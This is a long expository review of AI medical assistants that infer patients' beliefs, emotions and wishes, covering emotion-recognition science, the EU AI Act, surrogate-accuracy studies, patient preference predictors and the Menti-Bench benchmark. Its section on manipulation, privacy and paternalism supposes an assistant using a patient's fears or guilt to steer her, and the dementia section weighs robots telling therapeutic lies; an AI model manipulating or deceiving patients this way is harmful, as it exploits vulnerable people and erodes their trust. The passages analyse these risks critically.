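Fei and Zhao want medical assistants to take account of fear and distress, but a camera may not be able to detect these reliably from a patient's face. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown. Barrett told The Times that people scowl on about 25 per cent of the occasions when they are angry (*Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019).

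A system that relies on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss about three quarters of angry moments. Its false alarm rate depends on how often people scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or bright light. If a patient is angry 10 per cent of the time and scowls during 10 per cent of the rest (both figures are invented), the probability that a scowling patient is angry is only 22 per cent.

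Even professional actors do not portray a given emotion with a consistent facial expression. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial poses that were even moderately reliable and specific. Viewers also judged the same photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

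The best evidence for having machines infer minds comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a study of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 videos. Their facial responses predicted the average emotional experience of each video with high accuracy, and most facial movements had similar meanings across the cultures. But expressions varied greatly between individuals. An average over many viewers is less useful to a bedside assistant, which deals with a single patient whose face may show little.

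A facial expression is therefore weak evidence of emotion, and an assistant should combine it with the situation and with what the patient says. The objection barely applies to inferring a person's beliefs from what she could see, because that depends on her line of sight rather than her expression.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged, as shown in the marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

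The Act's preamble cites both the doubtful science and the imbalance of power between employers and staff. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a chatbot that infers distress from typed words falls outside it. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. The ban itself does not mention them, but the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering them too. Neither the definition nor the ban mentions beliefs.

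The EU ban on emotion recognition in the workplace protects a hospital's nurses but not its patients. A delivery robot is not allowed to judge from a nurse's voice whether she is annoyed with it, but a system may judge a patient's mood. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, under the European Commission's guidelines systems aimed at customers must not also track employees, which is hard to guarantee on a busy ward. The guidelines also treat any space where someone works as a workplace, which would require a robot in a private home to ignore a visiting carer's feelings.

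The medical exception is narrow too. The guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and exclude general monitoring for stress or burnout. Emotion recognition that is not banned counts as high-risk and carries further duties, but *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the July amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027. Until then, the Act sets few specific obligations for a companion robot that reads its owner's face at home.

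### Manipulation, privacy and paternalism

Accurate inferences can also do harm. If an assistant has worked out that a patient dreads being a burden, it could get her to accept a sedative by mentioning how tired her daughter looks. The Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and, separately, the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Both prohibitions apply only where the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If the sedative does the patient no harm, the remark about her daughter may well be lawful.

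Leaving mental states out of the design would not remove this danger. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a program that learned a negotiation game from records of human play and did about as well as one that reasoned explicitly about its opponent's mind. Similarly, a reminder system rewarded for every tablet taken could learn to use guilt, even if none of its variables represents guilt. Inspectors can at least examine an explicit model of mental states.

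Privacy is harder to protect when a machine infers what a patient thinks, because the inference creates information she never chose to disclose. If an assistant records that she distrusts her doctor, the record can affect her care even if it is wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority found that a bank had broken data protection law by analysing the emotions of customers and staff on recorded calls, and ordered it to stop. A robot could discard each estimate after acting on it, but then it could not tell the doctor that a patient forgets her tablet on half the days, which the doctor needs to know.

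An assistant that estimates what a patient "really" wants also has a ready excuse for ignoring what she says. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a machine that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It considers many goals that a person might have and tries to keep as many as possible within her reach. In simplified form, with the setting they suggest, they measure her power as

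Power = log₂ Σ (probability of attaining each goal)²

If she can bring about any of four outcomes with certainty, the sum is 4 and her power is 2 bits. If each attempt would work only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power is zero, the same as if she could bring about only one outcome with certainty. A robot that makes her home this unreliable therefore takes away as much power as one that removes three of her four options.

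Locking up the pills would reduce what the patient can do, but so would illness from an overdose. A robot with this objective would have a reason to warn her about the second tablet, and to choose the warning over the lock if the warning worked. Heitzig and Potham argue from stylised situations that such a machine would also tend to follow orders and accept correction. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

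The proposal avoids inferring wants, but it still requires a model of how people behave given each possible goal, including what they know and what mistakes they make. That model has to account for a patient who takes a second tablet while trying to stay well, so it has to include her false belief. The measure also gives every goal equal weight. The patient may care more about walking to the garden than about a dozen things she could do in bed, but a robot that counts options could protect those dozen things at the expense of the walk.

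### Asking instead of inferring

A robot could avoid many of these problems by asking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot can decide when to ask. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the robot adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

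Those probabilities may be badly off, so the researchers calibrate them on 400 scenarios with known right answers. They score each scenario as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a higher score means the model did worse. For a target of 85 per cent success, the basic version of the method uses the 341st-smallest score as the cutoff. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

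If only one option survives, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks. With the plastic bowl at 0.5 and the metal one at 0.4, both survive and the robot asks which to use. With 0.8 and 0.1, only the plastic bowl survives, so the robot picks it up. The success rate holds even if the language model is poor, because a poor model leads to a higher cutoff score, so more options survive and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues report that their robots reached the target success rate with 10 to 24 per cent less human help than the methods they compared them with. Language models have improved a lot since 2023, but the procedure works with any model that gives probabilities.

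The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration scenarios and the person answers correctly. If the robot asks in 40 per cent of situations and one answer in ten is wrong, the guaranteed success rate could fall from 85 to 81 per cent. In dementia care, wrong answers would probably be more common, and they would concentrate on the matters where the robot most needs help.

False beliefs cause a more basic problem because the robot may not ask for clarification at all. "Bring me my pills" is a clear instruction when there is only one bottle. Only one option survives the cutoff, so the robot fetches the bottle, although the patient has already had her dose and wrongly believes she hasn't. The method of Ren and colleagues detects doubt about which action is correct, but not about whether she should be asking for pills. If the people who labelled the calibration scenarios counted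 obeying the instruction as correct, the robot would even record the double dose as a success.

Asking about the dose helps only if the robot has an independent record, such as the dispenser's log, to compare with the answer. Without one, the robot learns only what the patient believes and may treat that as fact. A woman who wrongly thinks she has taken her tablet will say that she needs nothing. People cannot report that one of their beliefs is false, because once they realize it is false they no longer hold it. For some users even a simple question is too difficult, and the handwashing prompters tested with people who have dementia work by watching them.

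The robot can ask a better question by including the evidence: "The dispenser opened at eight this morning. Do you remember taking the tablet?" The patient can then correct the robot if someone else opened the dispenser. If she still can't remember, the robot can ask a nurse or a relative, though this gives her less privacy.

### Whether to correct a false belief

Suppose a woman with dementia asks a robot when her husband will be home, and the robot has correctly established that he died six years ago, that she believes he is alive and that she wants to see him. These facts do not determine what it should say. Human carers face the same situation daily and have disagreed for decades about how to answer.

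Some favour gentle correction, called reality orientation. They argue that she is entitled to the truth about her own life and cannot make decisions, or grieve, without it. This argument is most persuasive early in the illness, when she may remember the answer. Later, she may hear of his death as if for the first time, be devastated, forget the conversation within the hour and ask again. Each correction then distresses her just as much and leaves her no better informed.

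Advocates of validation respond to the feeling behind the question. A carer might tell her that she must miss him, and ask how they met. This avoids both the lie and the shock, and often gives her what she wanted, which may be company more than information. Critics find it evasive, and it fails if she asks outright whether he is dead.

Others accept telling her that he is at work and will be back later, which they call a therapeutic lie. It may calm her at once and stop her going out at night to look for him. The objections are that it treats her as someone to be managed, that staff can use it for their own convenience as easily as for her peace of mind, and that she may find out in a clearer moment and stop trusting the people she depends on.

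Deception is harder to defend when a robot does it. A daughter who tells her mother this lie knows her, can see how she reacts, and has to answer to the rest of the family, while a manufacturer that programs it into thousands of robots knows none of the people who will hear it. The mother may also need to believe the robot an hour later, when it tells her that she has already taken her tablet.

The tablet is an easier case. If she believes the dose is still due, she can injure herself within the hour by taking it again. Correcting her is quick and rarely painful, so a robot should normally do it, and call someone if she doesn't accept the correction. Her belief about her husband is dangerous only if she acts on it. Early in her illness, she can say how she would like people to answer such questions later, and a robot could follow those instructions. Her family may still have to decide what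 to do if she later begs the robot for the truth.

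## Clinical studies: how patients' beliefs and wishes govern what they do

The case for machines that track mental states depends on whether these states strongly influence what patients do. It also depends on how well people read patients, since a robot that often misreads a patient may still do better than her doctor or daughter. Medical researchers have measured both, mostly with questionnaires.

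### What patients think of their medicines

People with long-term conditions fail to take about half of their prescribed medicine as directed, according to *Understanding Patients' Adherence-Related Beliefs about Medicines Prescribed for Long-Term Conditions* (Horne, Chapman and colleagues, 2013). The paper pooled 94 studies of 25,072 patients to see how closely adherence follows what patients believe about their medicine. All the studies used the same questionnaire, which asks how much patients think they need the drug (necessity beliefs) and how much they worry about what it may do to them (concerns).

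The results are odds ratios, 1.74 for necessity and 0.50 for concerns. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a patient with a 50 per cent chance of taking her medicine as prescribed has odds of 1. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something else changes. Horne and colleagues interpret these ratios as the change that goes with a rise of one standard deviation, or the step from an average patient to one who scores higher than about 84 per cent of patients. If the average patient's chance is 50 per cent, a patient one step higher on necessity has a 64 per cent chance, and a patient one step higher on concerns has about a third.

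Those differences between groups are large, but they give a robot only limited help with one patient. In *The necessity–concerns framework predicts adherence to medication in multiple illness conditions* (2016), Foot, La Caze and colleagues reported the same relationship as correlations with adherence of 0.17 for necessity, −0.18 for concerns and 0.24 for the gap between the two scores. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in adherence. If both measures follow a bell curve, a robot that used the gap to guess whether a patient's adherence was above or below the median would be right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Foot and colleagues call the effects mostly small, but no smaller than those of other known predictors.

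The results also vary widely around these averages. Only about half of the comparisons in Horne and colleagues' review found a statistically significant link between necessity beliefs and adherence. The link was stronger in asthma (odds ratio 2.61) than in stroke and heart disease (1.40). Among 344 glaucoma patients in Singapore, greater concern went with better adherence (odds ratio 2.8). An assistant that always treated worry as a warning sign of poor adherence would therefore misjudge some whole groups of patients, even though it would be right on average.

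In 83 of the 94 studies, researchers measured adherence by asking patients. Where they used pill counts, pharmacy records, blood tests or similar objective measures, the odds ratio for concerns was 0.73, compared with 0.49 for self-report. In the earlier example, the worried patient's chance would be 42 per cent instead of 33. Horne and colleagues suspect that patients with doubts hide their missed doses, which would make the true link stronger than the surveys show. The weaker result from objective measures suggests the opposite, at least for concerns, because worried patients may be more willing to admit missing doses. The ratio for necessity did not shrink, but the objective estimate is imprecise.

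Later work has mostly confirmed the link and added other factors. *The influence of patients' beliefs about medicines*, a review of research on older people living at home, found that beliefs mattered in 15 of 18 studies of adherence. *Psychological determinants of medication adherence in patients with hypertension* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the best-supported links were with self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can manage something (odds ratio 1.60), and with depressive symptoms (0.86). Both are mental states, but neither is an opinion about the drug. For psychiatric medicines, *Integrated Psychological–Behavioral Predictive Model Using Explainable Machine Learning* found a correlation of only 0.13 between necessity beliefs and adherence when it measured adherence by just the two questions about behaviour. That link was no longer statistically significant after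 adjustment for other psychological measures.

A machine that knew a patient's intentions perfectly would still often predict her behaviour wrongly. *Theory of planned behavior and adherence in chronic illness* combined 27 studies of a theory that derives intentions from attitudes, social pressure and a person's sense of control. The theory explained 33 per cent of the variation in patients' intentions, but only 9 per cent of the variation in their behaviour.

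These studies do not measure the false beliefs that Fei and Zhao's examples depend on. The man who is wrongly sure at eleven that his morning tablet is still due would answer a questionnaire about his medicine just as he did at breakfast. Horne and colleagues class forgetting as unintentional nonadherence, although they point out that people may forget a medicine more easily if they think it unimportant. The questionnaires provide good evidence that standing attitudes matter, but they provide hardly any evidence about how often patients are wrong about whether they have taken a dose.

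### Whether beliefs cause the behaviour

Most of the studies measured beliefs and adherence at the same time, so adherence could be influencing beliefs. A patient who keeps forgetting her tablets and feels no worse may conclude that she doesn't need them. Eighteen of Horne and colleagues' comparisons followed patients over time, and the odds ratios were similar (1.53 for necessity and 0.45 for concerns). That makes it less likely that behaviour explains the whole link, but a third factor still could, such as depression, which might make a patient both more worried about her drugs and more likely to miss them. *Medication adherence is associated with the necessity-concern differential*, a study of people newly diagnosed with Sjögren disease, presents its link between beliefs and adherence only as a hypothesis, because the estimate was imprecise and the statistical model explained only a modest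 part of the variation in adherence.

Experiments that change patients' beliefs come closer to showing that beliefs cause behaviour. *Changing Medication-Related Beliefs* (Sheils, Tillett and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 56 randomised trials, with 8,714 participants, of programmes such as pharmacist consultations, structured problem solving and text messages. On average, the programmes raised patients' belief in the need for their medicine by 0.36 of a standard deviation and reduced their concerns about it by 0.44. The shifts were larger in trials that also improved adherence.

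We would expect that pattern if beliefs drive behaviour, but the trials don't isolate the effect of beliefs. Helping a patient plan her day around her tablets may improve her adherence directly, and her opinion of the drug may improve as a by-product. The patients also knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own beliefs. Sheils and colleagues found at least some risk of bias in every trial.

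Even if the whole association were causal, which is a generous assumption, the gain would be modest. With Horne and colleagues' odds ratios, a rise of 0.36 in necessity would raise adherence from 50 to 55 per cent, and a fall of 0.44 in concerns would raise it from 50 to 57 per cent. Some of these programmes took many hours of staff time, and a medical assistant that addressed patients' doubts equally well would still not prevent most missed doses.

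Higher adherence isn't always the right goal. Horne and colleagues write that some patients who skip a medicine have made an informed choice, and that the doctor should then stop prescribing it.

### How well doctors and relatives know what patients want

Doctors often misjudge their patients' wishes. *Quantified patient preferences for lifestyle intervention programs for diabetes prevention* cites reviews in which doctors and patients usually had different preferences, and doctors underestimated how much the features of a treatment affected patients' decisions. With drugs for type 2 diabetes, the two groups largely agreed on which benefits mattered but ranked them differently. Medical records show a similar mismatch. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which the care orders on file agreed with patients' expressed wishes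 in only 30.2 per cent of cases. A hospital robot that relied on such records to learn what patients want would repeat the errors in them.

When a patient can't decide for herself, a surrogate, such as a relative, usually has to make the choice she would have made, which ethicists call a substituted judgment. In 2006, Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of how accurately surrogates do this. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and on a ventilator, and asked which treatments they would want. Each surrogate separately predicted the patient's answers. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs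 and 19,526 answers. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen themselves were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

Dementia research has produced similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71 per cent, with individual results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent.

When most patients want the same thing, a surrogate can score highly without knowing anything about the individual, so the 50 per cent that a coin would score is a poor baseline for the 68 per cent. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs answered questions about treatment for an acute stroke, and the surrogates' overall agreement was 76.5 per cent. The counts for three of its scenarios show how much the baseline matters, because they allow us to compare the surrogates with a rule that gives the majority's answer for everyone.

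| Choice | Surrogates right | Majority answer right | Patients with the minority wish whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Standard randomised trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

The rule is more accurate than the surrogates every time, although it identifies nobody with an unusual wish. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 in this study, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These low values help to explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, although the usual figure for their accuracy is 68 per cent. The description fits these stroke scenarios but is too harsh for the research as a whole,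 because chance agreement depends on how evenly patients' wishes divide.

Some surrogates' mistakes probably come from their own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* finds that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not put their own aside entirely, and suggests that differing attitudes to risk explain some of the errors. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88 per cent of patients and 65 per cent of family members gave priority to independence in daily activities, while 37 per cent of patients and 52 per cent of family members gave priority to prolonging life. A relative who relied on their own priorities would therefore tend to choose more treatment than the patient wanted.

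Other surrogates aren't trying to predict what the patient would want, so their answers count as errors only if that was their task. In one survey that the life-story study cites, 78 per cent of surrogates cared more about the patient's well-being than about her preferences.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve surrogates' predictions, and *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, reports that planning for future care did not reliably make partners more accurate. Some small studies in the dementia review did find a benefit. In one with 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a member of the research team predicted her choices better than those who hadn't. Perhaps a third person with questions to ask makes the conversation more specific than families manage on their own.

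### Machines that predict a patient's wishes

If the majority's choice can predict a patient's wishes more accurately than a relative can, researchers can use a survey to find that choice. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor, which Annette Rid and David Wendler developed from this idea in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, values and treatment choices in hypothetical illnesses. For a patient who can no longer decide, a statistical model would then estimate what people like her usually want. Rid and Wendler argued that the model would be at least as accurate as a surrogate for an average person.

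Critics reply that a decision about a patient's life should follow from her own values, and that she would not give her age or religion as reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, respond with a second design, the P4. It is a large language model with extra training on material from the patient, which could include her messages, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment choices. Doctors or relatives would ask it what she would have wanted.

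Predicting a patient's preferences is attractive when the patient has left no instructions. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write instructions, and that the ones people do write often don't cover the situation that arises. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that many of these decisions have no medically superior option, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks.

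*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the P4 and proposes another AI tool instead. Cases where a P4 would be unnecessary or unhelpful are easy to construct. If a patient once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, the sister can show the doctor the message. If she never wrote anything on the subject, the P4 has to extrapolate from her holiday plans and her opinions about films. The P4 would be most useful between these extremes, where hundreds of scattered remarks point the same way and no relative has read them all, but nobody knows how many patients leave such a record.

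A second objection, made in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), is that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. A model trained on such data could treat the mistrust as a settled wish for more treatment. According to the paper, models based on the individual's own data should do much better.

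*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of predicting patients' preferences. Many still thought that the surrogate should determine how to decide, whatever the patient would have preferred, and some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care. The other five would not use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

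It is not yet known whether a P4 would be accurate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* acknowledges that research has yet to show how AI compares with surrogates in predicting patients' preferences. A recent pilot, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), tested how clinical language models respond in the easier case where a patient's values are stated outright. The models differed in which values they favoured by default and in how far they adjusted to the patient's. A predictor built on such a model might fill gaps in a patient's record with the values the model favours by default.

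A fair test would put the same questions to the predictor and the relatives, keep the patient's answers out of the training data, and compare both with the majority rule. Without that comparison, the result could easily mislead. On the clot-removal question, a predictor that scored 90 per cent would beat the relatives' 87 per cent, but it could do so by predicting "no" for nearly everyone.

### Wishes that depend on the question

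All these accuracy figures depend on the patient having a stable wish to predict. In the palliative care consultations observed for *Patient participation in palliative care decisions*, most patients arrived with no preference about their treatment options and had not expected to face the decisions. They formed a view while the doctor suggested options and asked for their opinion. This supports Jung's argument that people often work out what they mean together. A machine that assigns a probability to what the patient wants before such a conversation may be estimating a preference the patient has not yet formed.

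How people are asked about a patient's wishes also affects their answers. The life-story study cites a review in which surrogates predicted more accurately when they had to choose one option and when researchers explicitly told them to use substituted judgment. *The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions* reports that every patient named a specific preferred treatment after seeing the doctor, and says some may have given the answer they thought the doctor or a relative wanted. The patients answered privately on a tablet computer, so this pressure may persist even when the doctor is out of the room.

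About 30 per cent of patients change their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to foresee, according to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. A P4 trained on ten years of a woman's messages might accurately describe what she wanted before she became ill, but not what she wants now.

Surrogates have the hardest task because the patient can't answer. A medical assistant at home can usually ask, but the patient's reply may not show what she wants. If the assistant asks "Shall I remind you at eight every evening?" and she says yes, she may want the reminder, or she may have agreed only because it offered no other option. Storing her yes as a lasting preference could turn a polite answer into an instruction, so the assistant should offer alternatives and ask again after a week of reminders.

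## Benchmark tests of robots and world models

A patient's wishes can depend on how someone asks about them, so it is hard to tell whether a machine has identified them correctly. Benchmarks avoid this difficulty by using fictional people. The writer of each scene decides what the characters believe and want, and a system's answer counts as correct if it matches the writer's.

### Fei and Zhao's experiment

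Fei and Zhao built Menti-Bench, a benchmark of 448 scenes made up of 320 written stories, 100 sets of pictures and 28 short videos with sound. Each scene stops just before someone acts. A language model then picks that person's most likely next action from six options.

In one scene, Amy has an unfinished painting on her desk in a student dormitory. Earlier that week, her friend Lisa told her to ask before moving Lisa's gear. Lisa now drops a sports bag on the chair in front of the desk, which hides the painting, and says she thought Amy was done for the day. In one option, Amy moves the bag herself while Lisa stands nearby, which would be a misread norm. In the correct answer, Amy says that the painting still needs work and asks Lisa to move the bag. Both actions clear the chair, so a system that ignores Lisa's rule has little reason to prefer the correct one.

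The test system, MENTIS, is a sequence of prompts to a language model, with no extra training. It has six stages, and the first four put the steps of Fei and Zhao's theory into practice:

1. It turns the scene into a structured record, with a physical part (the bag is on the chair) and a mental part (Lisa wrongly thinks Amy has finished).
2. It works out what Amy can perceive and infer. This leaves out the exact position of the painting, because the bag hides it.
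3. It splits each option into a physical action and its meaning.
4. It predicts the physical and mental states that would follow from each option.
5. It scores each option on three questions: would Amy choose it given her beliefs and goals, is it physically possible, and is it socially appropriate?
6. An ordinary program, outside the language model, picks the option with the highest combined score.

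Fei and Zhao ran MENTIS with eight language models, five from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and compared it with simpler ways of asking the same models. They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's choices of an option that are right, with recall, the share of the cases where that option is correct that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

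For example, A is the correct answer in 73 of the scenes. If a system answers A 80 times and is right 60 times, its precision for A is 75 per cent, its recall is 82 per cent and its F1 is 78 per cent. Fei and Zhao average the F1 scores for the six letters. Each letter is the correct answer about equally often, so this average is close to the percentage of right answers.

| What the model does | Mean F1, eight models |
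|---|---|
| Sees only the options, not the scene | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons before answering | 74.6 |
| Reasons six times and takes a vote | 77.9 |
| Writes free-form notes on the situation first | 80.3 |
| Fills in the structured physical and mental record first | 82.6 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
| MENTIS without the physical part | 71.4 |
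| MENTIS predicting the two parts independently | 81.5 |
| People answering the same questions | 98.5 |

MENTIS did best with all eight models. On average, it got about 394 scenes right, compared with 284 when the models answered directly. Nearly half of that improvement came from letting the models reason before they answered, which is not specific to mental states.

### Is the mental part necessary?

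Fei and Zhao conclude that explicit mental world modeling is "necessary for predicting human decisions". Removing the mental part lowered the average score by 12.1 points, or about 54 scenes, and removing the physical part lowered it by 16.5 points. These results are consistent with their theory, which requires both parts, but the physical record mattered more on average, even in scenes written to test social understanding.

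The 12.1 points are hard to interpret because the scoring stage of MENTIS uses the structured record, not the original story. Without the mental part of the record, it has less information than a model that reads the story and answers. The models that reasoned six times and voted had no explicit record of anyone's mind, yet they scored 77.9, slightly more than MENTIS without the mental part of its record. An explicit record evidently helps, but "necessary" is too strong, since a system without one gets more than three quarters of the scenes right.

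The same ablation could also understate how much ignoring mental states hurts performance. The physical part of the record includes what people say, where they look and what their faces show. If it contains Lisa's remark that she thought Amy was done, a language model can infer Lisa's belief without a separate entry for it. A robot that represented only objects, as the kitchen robot does, might do much worse than 75.8.

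The gain may also come from the extra computation MENTIS uses on each scene. Besides reading the scene and scoring the results, it makes twelve predictions, a physical and a mental outcome for each of six options. Fei and Zhao control for computation only with the vote over six answers. Because the vote scored ten points lower, they infer that extra computation can't explain the gain, but they report no comparison in which both methods use the same number of model calls or the same amount of text.

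One row of the table still supports them. Models that wrote free-form notes before answering scored 80.3, higher than the vote, and probably used less computation. Writing down the situation therefore seems to help more than answering repeatedly. But the notes could be about anything, so this doesn't show that the benefit came from considering mental states. A better control would keep every stage of MENTIS, including the side-by-side scoring of options, but replace the predictions about mental states with something else, such as arguments for and against each option.

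In the full system, the predictions of physical and mental outcomes each take the whole current state into account. A version that predicts the two independently scored 81.5 on these scenes, 6.4 points lower than the full system and slightly below the 82.6 of a version that records the current state and predicts nothing. Designers therefore can't assume that adding predictions about people will help if the physical and mental outcomes are predicted separately.

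Explicit structure also helped the strongest models least. MENTIS beat the vote by 11.7 points with GPT-4.1 and by 7.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain with the stronger model was still substantial, but future models may gain less.

Fei and Zhao's other main argument is that MENTIS helps most in interpersonal scenes, where hidden mental states matter most. They show this with GPT-5.6 Sol by comparing MENTIS with direct answers. The pattern is much weaker if the comparison is with the six-answer vote, as subtracting the scores in their results shows:

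| Type of scene | Number of scenes | Gain over direct answers | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 213 | 26.4 | 7.7 |
| Objects and resources | 126 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| Space and perception | 58 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| Risks and norms | 51 | 19.7 | 7.4 |

An appendix to the paper describes the benefit in interpersonal scenes as three times the benefit in scenes about objects, but 26.4 is slightly less than twice 14.0. Compared with the vote, the gains are almost the same in three of the four types. These gains also depend on few scenes, since 7.4 points in the risks and norms category is about four scenes. Most of the extra advantage in interpersonal scenes seems to come from reasoning and voting, which any language model can do without MENTIS.

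### What the answer key measures

How much the mental part contributes depends on which scenes the researchers chose. Fei and Zhao adapted theirs from earlier tests of theory of mind and social reasoning, and wrote wrong options that conflict with a character's beliefs or intentions, break a norm or have bad social consequences. This is a reasonable way to test whether a system can use such information, but it can't show how often a hospital delivery robot would need it.

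False beliefs, the subject of the kitchen example, are also rare in the benchmark. Fei and Zhao say that only "a handful" of the scenes depend entirely on one. Their experiment therefore provides much more evidence about goals, relationships and norms than about patients who are mistaken about whether they have taken a tablet.

The instructions are to choose the most likely next action, but the question in Amy's scene is what she *should* do. The researchers revised the answer key until each correct option was the "uniquely defensible" best action, so the answers are not records of what anyone did. People's score of 98.5 shows that they agree with the key, but not that they would behave that way, and many students in Amy's position would just move the bag.

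MENTIS mixes prediction and advice in the same way in its scoring. It lowers the scores of socially inappropriate actions and gives a zero to any action it classifies as unsafe or illegal. This makes sense for a robot choosing its own actions, but it is a serious flaw in a forecast of what a patient will do. If she is about to take a second dose, MENTIS could rule out the correct prediction because a second dose is dangerous.

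The norms in the answer key come from the English-speaking context in which the researchers wrote it. Fei and Zhao say that these norms are not universal and that a system would need recalibrating for another culture. Norms can also differ within one building. A nurse may expect a robot to interrupt her with a delivery, while a patient in the next room would find the same interruption rude.

### Where MENTIS makes its mistakes

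To locate the errors, Fei and Zhao replaced the output of individual stages with correct answers written by people, which they call oracles. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full system scored 90.7 without oracles. Correct predictions of each option's consequences raised the score by 3.5 points, a correct record of the scene by 2.8 and a correct account of what the person perceives by 1.7. Using the options' original wording instead of breaking them down added 0.7. All four changes together raised the score to 97.0.

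The separate gains add up to 8.7 points, but the combined gain is only 6.3, because one mistake can affect several stages. If MENTIS fails to record Lisa's rule about her gear, it will also fail to predict her annoyance when Amy moves the bag. Correcting either stage fixes the final answer, so the same improvement is counted under both oracles.

Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting how a situation will change is the main bottleneck. But the difference between 3.5 and 2.8 points amounts to only about three scenes, which is weak evidence for working on prediction before scene-reading. The correct predictions may also give away the answer by revealing much about which option the researchers prefer. The annotation mentions a broken norm and damage to the friendship for the option in which Amy moves the bag, and relief for the correct option.

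The experiment doesn't measure how errors build up, because MENTIS predicts only one step. *Beyond Large Language Models* tests its own system, MMEA, on sequences of events, alongside GPT-6 Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After each step, the action the model predicted as most likely is added to the history as if it had happened, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

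The test measures overall accuracy and the longest unbroken run of correct predictions. If a system predicts ten events and gets only the fifth wrong, its accuracy is 90 per cent but its longest run is five events. The paper reports that MMEA was more stable than the general models over long sequences, though MMEA's developers made that comparison themselves. The measure suits home care, where a robot that wrongly records the breakfast dose as taken may give bad advice for the rest of the day.

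### Estimating where someone thinks things are

Menti-Bench gives a system a written account or a few pictures and a list of possible actions, but a robot in a house has to gather its own evidence. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* tests whether a robot can use a camera with a depth sensor to estimate where a person thinks the objects in her home are. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology ran the test in VirtualHome, a simulated household.

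A person comes home to find most of the objects moved and walks quickly through the rooms while a robot follows. The robot keeps its own map of the objects and a second map of where she thinks they are. It uses the direction of her hips and shoulders and the position of the walls to estimate what she can see.

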